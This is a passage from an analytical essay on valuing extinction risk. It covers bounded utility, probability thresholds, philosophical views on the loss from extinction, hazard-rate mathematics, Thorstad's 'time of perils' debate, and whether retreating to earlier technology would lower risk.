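Wilkinson has since found a problem for people who do maximize expected value. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, starts from the Pasadena game, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8 and so on, with gains and losses alternating. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

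In this order, the sum approaches about 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, so that the sum begins 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4, it approaches about 1.04. We can get any total we like by reordering the terms. Nothing in the game favors one order over another, so the game has no expected value, even though every payoff is finite.

Any gamble that includes a chance of playing this game also has no expected value. If someone might one day play it for moral stakes, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, and so is that of every choice that affects the future. Wilkinson admits that we may know nobody ever will. He puts more weight on a model of the distant future, beyond the point where our evidence runs out, in which clusters of life reproduce and spread. He argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of future value that also has no expected value. A planner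 who relied on expected value alone could then never say that reducing the risk of extinction was better than leaving it unchanged.

The model is speculative, as he says. Ng's physical limits would remove the problem if we could be certain of them. Wilkinson proposes adding a stronger rule for comparing gambles of this kind. He also considers becoming sensitive to risk, for example by using a utility scale that flattens out, but doesn't endorse it.

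### Putting a ceiling on value

Bounded utility, a scale with a floor and a ceiling that no outcome passes, keeps every expected value finite and well defined. For example, we could give a future with *n* good lives a utility of

*n* / (*n* + 10¹¹).

A hundred billion lives then score 0.5 and 10¹⁶ lives score 0.99999, but no number of lives scores 1. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about 0.000001 whether the future would hold 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵², so a slight credence in the larger figure no longer determines the planner's choice. She would also refuse if the devil offered to trade her a guaranteed future of 10¹⁶ lives for a 99.9 percent chance of 10⁵².

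But the scale has odd effects on more ordinary choices. Suppose a project would add a billion good lives this century, whatever happened afterward, and the risk that humanity then dies out is 1 percent. The project is worth about 0.0001, a hundred times as much as the cut in risk. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case in which humanity dies out, because if humanity survives, the total is already near the ceiling and another billion lives add about a trillionth. If the risk of extinction were only one in a million, the project would do the billion people just as much good, but removing the risk would be worth a hundred times as much as the project.

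Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which the historians of a utopia report an equally happy past. One policy would help a few people, but only if the histories are lies, while another would help everybody if they are true. A bounded scale could favor the first policy. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that bounded utility, which people adopt to avoid long shots, also favors some strange ones.

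*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, raises a further difficulty. If the universe already contains enormous alien populations, human actions change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so the planner would act much as if her scale had no ceiling.

The other difficulty is that value may have a low upper limit but no lower limit. Even if it is plausible that a wonderful world of a hundred billion people is nearly as good as any world could be, it is much less plausible that a world of torture is nearly as bad as any world could be, since making it ten times bigger seems to make it many times worse. If there is no lower limit, the worst futures outweigh the best ones. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, and filling them all with misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the wonderful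 world is good. A planner who gave this more than a one-in-10²² chance would have to conclude that survival is bad on balance, which could turn the case for preventing extinction into a case for causing it.

### Rounding small chances down to zero

The seemingly simpler rule of ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold has a problem, because we can divide any outcome into finer ones. "Ten years of happy life" might have a probability of one-half, but each exact way those years could go has a probability close to zero. If we ignored all of these, we would be ignoring the ten years as well.

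Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. If the threshold were one in 100,000, the planner would set aside the best and the worst outcomes that together have less than that probability. This makes the value of a gamble change abruptly at the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. A probability of 0.000011 also still counts in full, so a large enough benefit with that probability is better than any certain benefit.

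The repair also fails to stop Balfour's mugger. If the overall risk of extinction is 1 percent, extinction and survival are both far too likely to ignore. Buying the pint lowers the probability of extinction by only 10⁻¹⁵, but the planner still values this at about ten lives. To refuse, she would have to ignore small *changes* in probability, which brings back the problem of the thousand projects.

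### Disagreement about whether there is a further loss

All these calculations assume that the absence of future people is a loss, which many philosophers deny. Philosophers' views on extinction fall into three broad groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, through suffering and early death. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterward is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence, though most condemn killing anyone to achieve it.

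The three groups disagree most clearly about a painless extinction, such as one in which everyone freely decides not to have children and the species dies out over a century or so. On an equivalence view, this need not be bad. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian with a further-loss view, considered such a universal refusal to have children a monstrous crime. David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome it.

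On an equivalence view, a sudden end to humanity is as bad as about eight billion deaths, so a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth 8,000 lives instead of ten billion. At $10 million for each statistical life, that cut would still justify spending $80 billion. But the equivalence view reverses Parfit's comparison, because the last 80 million deaths add little to the 7.9 billion before them.

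On an equivalence view, extinction is a finite loss, because the view counts only harms to people who are alive when the end comes, and there are finitely many of them. The total could be infinite only if one person's death or suffering were infinitely bad, in which case every fatal car crash would be an infinite loss too. Someone who calls extinction infinitely bad therefore holds a further-loss view, and a demanding one. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* lists the ethical questions on which the importance of avoiding extinction depends, including whether it matters that people exist in the future at all and whether additional periods of flourishing matter less as they accumulate. A person who answers yes to both, or who locates the loss in unfinished science and forgotten music, can consider the further loss real but modest.

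A planner who is unsure can't settle this by choosing infinity to be safe. A pro-extinctionist could also claim that ending human suffering would be infinitely good, and if the planner gives both claims some credence, the expected value of survival is undefined. With finite values, she can at least calculate it. If she gives only 1 percent credence to the further-loss view, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, and the rest to the equivalence view, the one-in-a-million cut is worth about 100 million lives. Nearly all of that value comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. A different estimate of the number of future lives, or a little credence in pro-extinctionism, can still change the answer.

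### The value of what survives

Even on a further-loss view, it doesn't follow that survival should come first. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a choice about bioweapons. Small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also make civilization more authoritarian and less diverse, and so reduce the value of the future by 5 percent for as long as the future lasts. If a future without this government is worth 100 units, the expected values are

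without it: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with it: 1 × 95 = 95.

The government adds one unit by making survival more likely and takes away five by making it less valuable. Maxipok recommends it anyway.

The size of the future doesn't change this result. The government still does 4 percent worse with 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² in place of 100. A huge value for survival can outweigh ordinary present benefits, but it has no advantage over other things that change the value of the whole future proportionally.

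Maxipok would still work if nearly every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless, because survival would then bring almost all of the value or none of it. Bostrom says that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggests that any sufficiently good civilization might gradually find its way to the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it.

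A low ceiling on value would also make most futures nearly as good as possible. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for ordinary success to reach it and high enough that the world isn't near it already. Alternatively, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than the usual ones, making everything else nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this. It points out that different groups might divide the available resources, and if only some used their share in the best way, the future could have any value in between.

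This argument is convincing, but its example depends on the authoritarian government lasting forever. If the government lasted only 1,000 years out of a billion, a 5 percent loss during that time would reduce the value of the whole future by one part in 20 million, and removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would be far more important. *Beyond Existential Risk* claims that a permanent lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. The two main routes it gives are advanced AI that could enforce a constitution indefinitely and a division of space among groups that could each defend their territory forever. No known institution has lasted even 10,000 years, so the claim depends on technologies that don't yet exist.

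If lasting effects of this kind are possible, a planner needs to know how much any way of lowering the risk of extinction raises the chance of survival and how much it changes the value of the life that survives. A plan that raises the chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent, a relative gain of a tenth, is a mistake if it permanently makes the future a fifth less valuable.

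## Survival over long periods and the need for falling risk

A 99 percent chance of survival means little until we know what period it covers. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving each century, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 0.004 percent chance of lasting 100,000. To judge a long-run plan, we need to know its extinction hazard in each period, which is the probability of extinction in that period if humanity has survived until then. If *r*₁ is the hazard in the first period, *r*₂ the hazard in the second and so on, the chance of lasting *t* periods is

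(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₜ).

If the risk of extinction is 10, 5 and 1 percent in three successive centuries, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85 percent.

If the hazard *r* is the same in every period, the chance of surviving *t* periods is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 0.1 percent a year, life expectancy is 1/*r*, or 1,000 years. The half-life, the time until the chance of survival falls to one-half, is 693 years. Life expectancy is longer because a small chance of lasting several thousand years raises the average. At this hazard, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

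With a lower hazard, the chance of survival falls in the same way, but more slowly. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a 0.001 percent risk per thousand years. Even at that hazard, the chance of lasting a billion years is again about one in 22,000, because a billion years is ten times the life expectancy, just as 10,000 years was ten times the life expectancy at the higher hazard.

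### How fast the risk has to fall

Any constant hazard above zero makes eventual extinction certain. Humanity has some chance of never dying out only if the hazard is below 1 in every period and the hazards over all periods add up to a finite number.

The chance of surviving a period with hazard *r* is 1 − *r*, which is never more than *e*^(−*r*). The chance of surviving every period is therefore at most *e* to the power of minus the sum of the hazards, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, there is a date after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one-half, so the chance of dying out after that date is also less than one-half. The chance of reaching that date is above zero because it is the product of a finite number of positive chances. The chance of lasting forever is therefore above zero too.

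| Hazard in successive centuries | Sum of the hazards | Chance of lasting a million centuries | Chance of never dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | infinite | almost zero | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the number of the century) | infinite | 24% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (half as much each century) | 20% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the hazard falls toward zero, but extinction is still certain. Yet the chance of survival shrinks so slowly that life expectancy is infinite. The same was true for the person who thought every constant risk per century equally likely. Her hazards for successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They fall because each century humanity survives would be evidence that the true risk is low, not because the world is getting safer.

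Even if extinction risk falls rapidly at first, a small risk that never goes away makes eventual extinction certain. Such a risk also kept the totals finite in Rethink Priorities' scenarios. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán notes that the proof of finite value fails if the risk declines exponentially to zero. Humanity then has a chance of lasting forever, and its expected number of good years is infinite.

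### When extinction is only a matter of time

Physics may rule out surviving forever. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and in roughly a billion years it will probably make Earth too hot for people. They might move to another star, but that star would eventually burn out too. If humanity eventually uses up all the energy within its reach, the hazard rises to 1, and earlier caution cannot prevent extinction.

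If a person gives extinction a utility of minus infinity whenever it happens, delaying it has no value by her own measure. She presumably means that later extinction is better than earlier extinction. A plan is safer than another if it gives humanity a better chance of survival at every date. But one plan may be safer for the next few centuries and another safer after that, so she needs some way of weighing dates against each other.

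It is hard to find a rule for ranking plans that puts survival above everything else. Maximizing the chance of surviving to a cut-off date requires an arbitrary choice of date. A planner could instead compare the risks in the first year and use later years only to break ties, but she would then accept certain extinction next year to lower this year's risk by one part in a trillion. Ranking plans by life expectancy avoids both problems but can favor extreme gambles. Suppose one plan guarantees exactly 1,000 more years, while another offers a one-in-1,000 chance of two million years and otherwise ends humanity tomorrow. The gamble has twice the life expectancy, so a planner using this rule would choose it despite a 99.9% chance of extinction tomorrow.

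The larger problem is that extinction can be delayed by a century, a day or a second. This brings back Stefánsson's objection to absolute thresholds, which extinction seemed to escape because a species either dies out or doesn't. If any delay outweighs everything else, the last generation should spend its remaining decades in misery to gain one more second. If a second isn't worth that much, the planner has to say what length of delay would justify the misery, and she is then weighing survival against other goods, which the infinite value was supposed to rule out.

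### What a safer century is worth

On a finite view, the value of delaying extinction can be the value of the life that the delay makes possible. Thorstad uses this idea in *High risk, low reward*, with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In this model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing after extinction has value. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1 percent.

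Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterward, which add up to *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of halving this century's extinction risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Reducing it from 20 percent to 10 is worth half a century of human life, and so is reducing it from 2 percent to 1. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the future that the action protects is shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

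This greatly reduces the value of small cuts in risk. If eight billion people live through the century, *v* is 800 billion years of life, and cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of itself is worth about ten months of one person's life. Someone who put that risk at 20 percent and assumed that surviving the century guaranteed 10¹⁶ future lives would value the same cut at 2,000 lives. Thorstad gets his result without denying that future people matter or that we should maximize expected value.

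He also varies the model. If we measure the cut in percentage points, it is worth less when background risk is high. A one-point cut is worth half of *v*, the value of one century, when the risk is 2 percent, but a twentieth of *v* when the risk is 20 percent. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent in every future century is worth only five-ninths of *v*.

Growth in the value of future centuries helps most when the risk is already low. If the value of a century rises with the square of time, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000*v* when the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5*v* when it is 20 percent. This is awkward for people who say both that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger has astronomical value. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

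### The time of perils

The best way to hold both views, Thorstad argues, is to believe that humanity is going through a "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The risk is high now, but if humanity survives the next few centuries, it will fall to a very low level and stay there. Let *N* be the number of perilous centuries, including this one, and let *S* be the value of the safe future after them. A cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

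*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*.

The first part, the gain during the perilous centuries, can never exceed *v*. The second part can be enormous. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, and then by the value of the safe future. With a 20 percent risk during the perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has these values:

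| Risk per century afterward | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

The period of danger therefore has to be short, and the safety afterward has to be nearly complete. Thorstad compares the situation to facing a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, you should do a great deal to improve your odds. But over a year your chance of surviving would be less than one in 10³⁵, so you would do better to enjoy the days you have.

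Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so they need to explain why the risk should fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. A country with 5 percent of the world's people bears about 5 percent of the loss from extinction, so Thorstad calculates that unity could make prevention at most 20 times as important to its government. He thinks a far larger change is necessary. But the risk could fall by more than governments' concern rises, since a modest increase in concern could be enough to produce a treaty that removed most of a particular danger.

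Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they should move workers and research from consumption into safety. He proves that under some conditions this shift drives the risk of extinction toward zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one toward it. And the proof assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they probably won't, because each country would rather leave the cost to others.

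*Contra Thorstad* replies that even a modest credence in lasting safety is enough to make preventing a catastrophe extremely valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to almost nothing, and a 10 percent chance that, after escaping one catastrophe, it would avoid all the others until then. Together, these chances make preventing the first catastrophe 100 times less valuable. If the original value was 10⁵² lives, it would still be 10⁵⁰.

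The arithmetic is right, and it holds in Thorstad's own model. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent per century forever, and a 10 percent chance that we are in a time of perils that lasts two centuries, after which the risk falls to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1,600*v*, and nearly all of that value comes from the less likely scenario.

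But both 10 percent figures are only illustrations. The post suggests one way the risk could fall, which is that very advanced AI might make extinction nearly impossible. Thorstad leaves that possibility aside as too difficult to settle in one paper. One commenter pointed out that the case for reducing risk now needs extra assumptions that many people will reject. Another said that in ordinary life, promises often become less credible as the rewards get larger. The reply is strong against someone willing to act on small chances of vast futures, but anyone who has already rejected fanaticism can object to it on the same grounds.

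### Lasting risks and transition risks

Each hazard discussed so far applies to a period of time, but some dangers come from a one-time change. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Whatever that risk was, it ended with the test. The risk of nuclear war has continued as long as nuclear weapons have existed, and if Schell is right that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build them, some risk would remain after disarmament.

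A lasting risk continues as long as the condition that causes it, while a transition risk arises during a change and ends when the change is complete. The difference matters when deciding whether to wait. Suppose humanity faces a lasting extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. Adopting a new technology could end that risk, but carries a 5 percent risk of extinction itself. If people adopt it now, they have a 95 percent chance of reaching safety. If they wait ten years, the chance falls to about 94 percent, unless they use the time to make the change safer. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the transition risk to about 4 percent or less. If they never adopt the technology, they avoid the 5 percent risk, but their chance of survival halves every 693 years.

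Transition risks accumulate even though each happens only once. If humanity goes through a hundred changes, each with a 5 percent risk of extinction, it has about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving them all. Spacing the changes out delays the danger but doesn't reduce it. To have any chance of lasting forever, humanity must either face a finite number of such changes or make them safer quickly enough that the risks add up to a finite total.

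Muñoz Morán models "great filters", which are stretches of unusually high risk with safer eras between them. Escaping a dying sun might be one. With his default settings, adding a second filter reduces the value of a temporary safety measure by about a fifth, so the case for acting now can hold even if the present danger isn't the last, but only if the later filters are few and survivable.

Safety measures also differ in how long they last. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, humanity faces about a 20 percent risk of extinction over the next century and 0.01 percent a year after that, in a universe that ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for just five years is worth about 29 years of life at today's level, because it lowers the chance of extinction by a little over half a percentage point and protects a future with an expected length of about 5,100 years. He suspects that few measures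 will work for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change. That may be long enough for a transition risk, but people have to keep renewing protection against a lasting one.

### Whether greater danger gives people more reason to act

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction can make people less willing to prevent it. They distinguish a person's own annual risk of death, *m*, from humanity's annual risk of extinction, *M*. A completely selfish person treats the two risks alike, because either death or extinction would stop her from enjoying her savings. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, can ignore *m*, because children replace those who die. But nobody would be left to replace humanity, so these people still multiply the value of a benefit *t* years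 away by (1 − *M*)ᵗ. A benefit a century away keeps about 90 percent of its value if *M* is 0.1 percent, but about 37 percent if *M* is 1 percent.

People who learn that extinction is more likely should therefore become more impatient. Growiec and Prettner infer that they will also invest less in preventing it, which would make it more likely still. But their model shows only the impatience, because nobody in it can spend anything to lower *M*. Growiec and Prettner also accept an exception for measures that people believe would work. This exception is large, because a measure that people expect to fail is a poor investment however patient they are.

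Impatience due to extinction risk probably explains little of the neglect. Growiec and Prettner report that economists' models usually discount the future by around 5 percent a year, and that the average in experiments is about 33 percent. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year adds very little to either figure.

Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, uses the example of a bushfire to separate the two effects. If a fire becomes more likely to destroy your house, you will want to spend less on decorating it, but you may want to spend more on clearing the brush around it. Similarly, a higher risk from something we can't control, such as a huge collision in space, gives us less reason to make sacrifices for the future, while a higher risk from something we can change may give us more. Even a risk we can change can either strengthen or weaken that reason as it rises, because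 it also makes the future that a safety measure protects less certain. Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, calls this result unexpected and works out the conditions for each case.

Thorstad's simple model can illustrate the conflict. Suppose each century carries a risk *a* that nobody can change and a risk *b* that people can reduce. Removing a fraction *f* of *b* this century raises the chance of survival by *fb*, and survival is worth *v*/(*a* + *b*), so the measure is worth

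*fv* × *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If both risks are 1 percent, this is half of *fv*. If only *b* rises to 9 percent, this rises to nine-tenths of *fv*, so people have more reason to act. If only *a* rises to 9 percent, this falls to one-tenth of *fv*, so they have less reason to act.

In a time of perils, the value of reducing risk also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and the safe future afterwards is very valuable, the value of a proportional cut in this century's risk depends mainly on *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1), which rises until *r* reaches 1/*N* and then falls. A higher risk per century therefore strengthens the case for action up to 50 percent if the danger lasts two centuries, but only up to 10 percent if it lasts ten. For a single transition followed by safety, a higher risk always makes a proportional cut more valuable.

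In surveys, people say they would give extinction more attention if it were more likely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* describes five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, and people thought it would have to be around 30 percent before preventing it became the highest priority. These answers are the opposite of what the paradox predicts, though respondents give up nothing by stating a priority in a survey.

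## Retreating to earlier technology

The most direct way to lower the extinction hazard is to give up whatever is raising it. Modern humans have survived asteroids, supervolcanoes, ice ages and epidemics for some 300,000 years, mostly with only stone tools. The dangers that worry researchers most, such as engineered viruses and advanced AI, come from technology that is recent or still being developed. If people went back to living roughly as their ancestors did, the extinction hazard might also fall back to what their ancestors faced.

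### How large the natural risk is

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how good those odds were from the length of time that humans have already survived. A constant natural risk of one in 87,000 a year would have given our species only a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. A risk of one in 14,000 would have given it about one chance in a million. Since the species did last, risks as high as these are hard to believe. A longer track record gives tighter bounds:

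| Track record | Annual risk that gives a 1-in-10 chance of lasting this long | Annual risk that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the least secure, because the genus survived while most of its species died out. A one-in-ten chance also doesn't justify 90 percent confidence that the true risk is lower, since that depends on what a person believed before seeing the fossils. But only a very strong prior belief could outweigh odds of a million to one. Ng's guess of one in 10,000 a year for extinction from all causes is higher than every figure in the table, so it makes sense only if people are adding to the natural risk.

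But surviving this long doesn't show that the danger of extinction was small. Bostrom warned in 2002 that even if life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligent observers evolve, any observers will still find themselves on a planet where life survived.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. For example, if humans typically die out within 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average, the few lineages that reach it must do so unusually early, so they will look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000. However slow the step is, the two bounds in the first row loosen only to about one in 53,000 and one in 12,000.

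The bounds fail if the step takes a fixed time. If science always needs 200,000 years, anyone able to ask the question will have a 200,000-year record of survival, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it rules out a lineage that develops science early. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The survival of other species provides a check that doesn't depend on our own luck. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals implies that a species lasts more than half a million years on average.

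### How large the human-made risk is

Nobody has a record like this for human-made dangers, so the published figures are judgments. Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe includes one in ten for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, *Extinction of the human species*, 2025). He gives nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). In a 2008 survey, experts on global catastrophes put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent.

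All these numbers involve guesswork. Thorstad considers Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high, and another pair of researchers described the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen as "extremely low", though not zero. Ord's figures cover permanent collapse as well as extinction. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the climate risk was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

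But human-made risk can be fairly small and still exceed the natural risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end the species, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000. That is more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. The one-in-1,000 figure is a supposition, and 1962 was not a typical year. But even a tenth of Ord's total would be about 14 times a natural risk of one in 87,000 a year.

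The case for retreat therefore doesn't depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss. If every century carried Ord's one-in-six risk, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. At a natural risk of one in 87,000 a year, it could expect to survive about 870 centuries. If a world without industry held only an eighth of today's population, its future would still contain over 20 times as many years of human life as a future at today's risk and population. This comparison assumes that today's risk would otherwise never fall and that the retreat would last.

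### Three levels of retreat

How much people would have to give up depends on how far back they go. They could stop developing a few dangerous technologies and keep everything else, return to 1930s technology from before nuclear weapons, or return to farming without industry.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writing as H.F., argued for something close to a selective halt. H.F. imagined more than 10,000 years in which people either never build AI that matches human abilities or ban it, and never try to upload minds or greatly extend lives. In H.F.'s view, the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. People would keep the food and medicine they have now but give up future benefits, such as the vaccines and cures that might come from the same genetic research as an engineered virus.

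By Ord's estimates, AI and engineered pandemics make up about four-fifths of the total risk, so halting both would remove most of it while giving up only a small fraction of what a deeper retreat would. The risks from nuclear weapons, climate change and natural hazards would remain, as would risks nobody has thought of yet. Unforeseen risks are harder to deal with because planners can't ban a technology before they know it is dangerous.

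*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates this with the atomic bomb. To someone who knows little physics, it seems absurd that bringing together two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, insisted that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen long believed that societies should pursue basic research freely and ban only its harmful applications, such as leaded gasoline. He now doubts that this rule can hold forever. Extending a selective halt to basic research would make it safer but much less selective.

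Returning to the technology of the 1930s would eliminate nuclear weapons, computers and genetic engineering, but people would still warm the climate by burning coal and oil. They would also lose mass-produced antibiotics, the polio and measles vaccines, and the high-yield crops that now feed a large share of the world. The world had a little over two billion people in the 1930s, about a quarter of today's population.

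It would also be an unstable place to stop. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States bombed Hiroshima 12 years later. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after that. Without its spies, it would probably have needed only another year or two. A society that had similar factories and already knew that such a bomb works could presumably build one at least as quickly.

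A return to farming would also remove the factories, and with them nearly all the human-made dangers except the warming that past emissions have already caused. But it would do enormous harm. In 1800, when almost nobody farmed with engines or manufactured fertilizer, the world had about a billion people. That is only a rough guide to how many people such farming could feed now, because modern knowledge of crops and soils might raise the number, while worn-out soils and a hotter climate might lower it. If the figure is anywhere near right, about seven in every eight people alive today could not be fed. The rest would live with the hunger and disease of that time, when something like half of all children died before adulthood.

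Nobody would have to starve if the population shrank through lower birth rates. At 1 percent a year, it would take about 210 years to fall from eight billion to one billion. A sensible planner would use that time to give up the most dangerous technologies first and farm machinery last. The early steps would then amount to a selective halt, and on Ord's figures they would achieve most of the reduction in risk. The later steps would require far greater sacrifices and remove much less risk, unless unforeseen dangers turn out to be large.

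### Enforcement and holdouts

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, so the hypothesis could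 be true even if no technology threatened extinction.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. But he calls a general renunciation of technology "exceedingly unpromising", because it would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things. A planner willing to accept permanent stagnation in exchange for survival would still need everyone to comply.

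The history of nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent for retreating to earlier technology. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they were in danger of annihilation, and they could have saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of most of their warheads. Yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom also imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 percent chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

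The further the world retreats to earlier technology, the more a country gains by secretly keeping weapons that the others have given up. A country that hides a few warheads today has an advantage over its rivals, but one that hid some tanks and aircraft in a world of farmers could conquer everyone else. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to keep something back and to suspect the others of doing the same, even if all of them preferred a world in which nobody did.

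Bostrom describes enforcement that might stop individuals from misusing a black-ball technology. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers watch the doubtful cases and can send the police. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. Bostrom also thinks that controlling states would require effective global governance. He warns that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government guided by a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not decide whether the protection would be worth it overall. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

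Surveillance of this kind might help enforce a selective halt. It can't enforce a return to farming, because farmers without industry could not make the tags. If a small group of enforcers kept the necessary technology, they would have the same power over everyone else that makes a holdout dangerous. Without such a group, the ban would depend on custom and local informers, which would have to work on every continent for thousands of years.

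### Knowledge that outlasts the retreat

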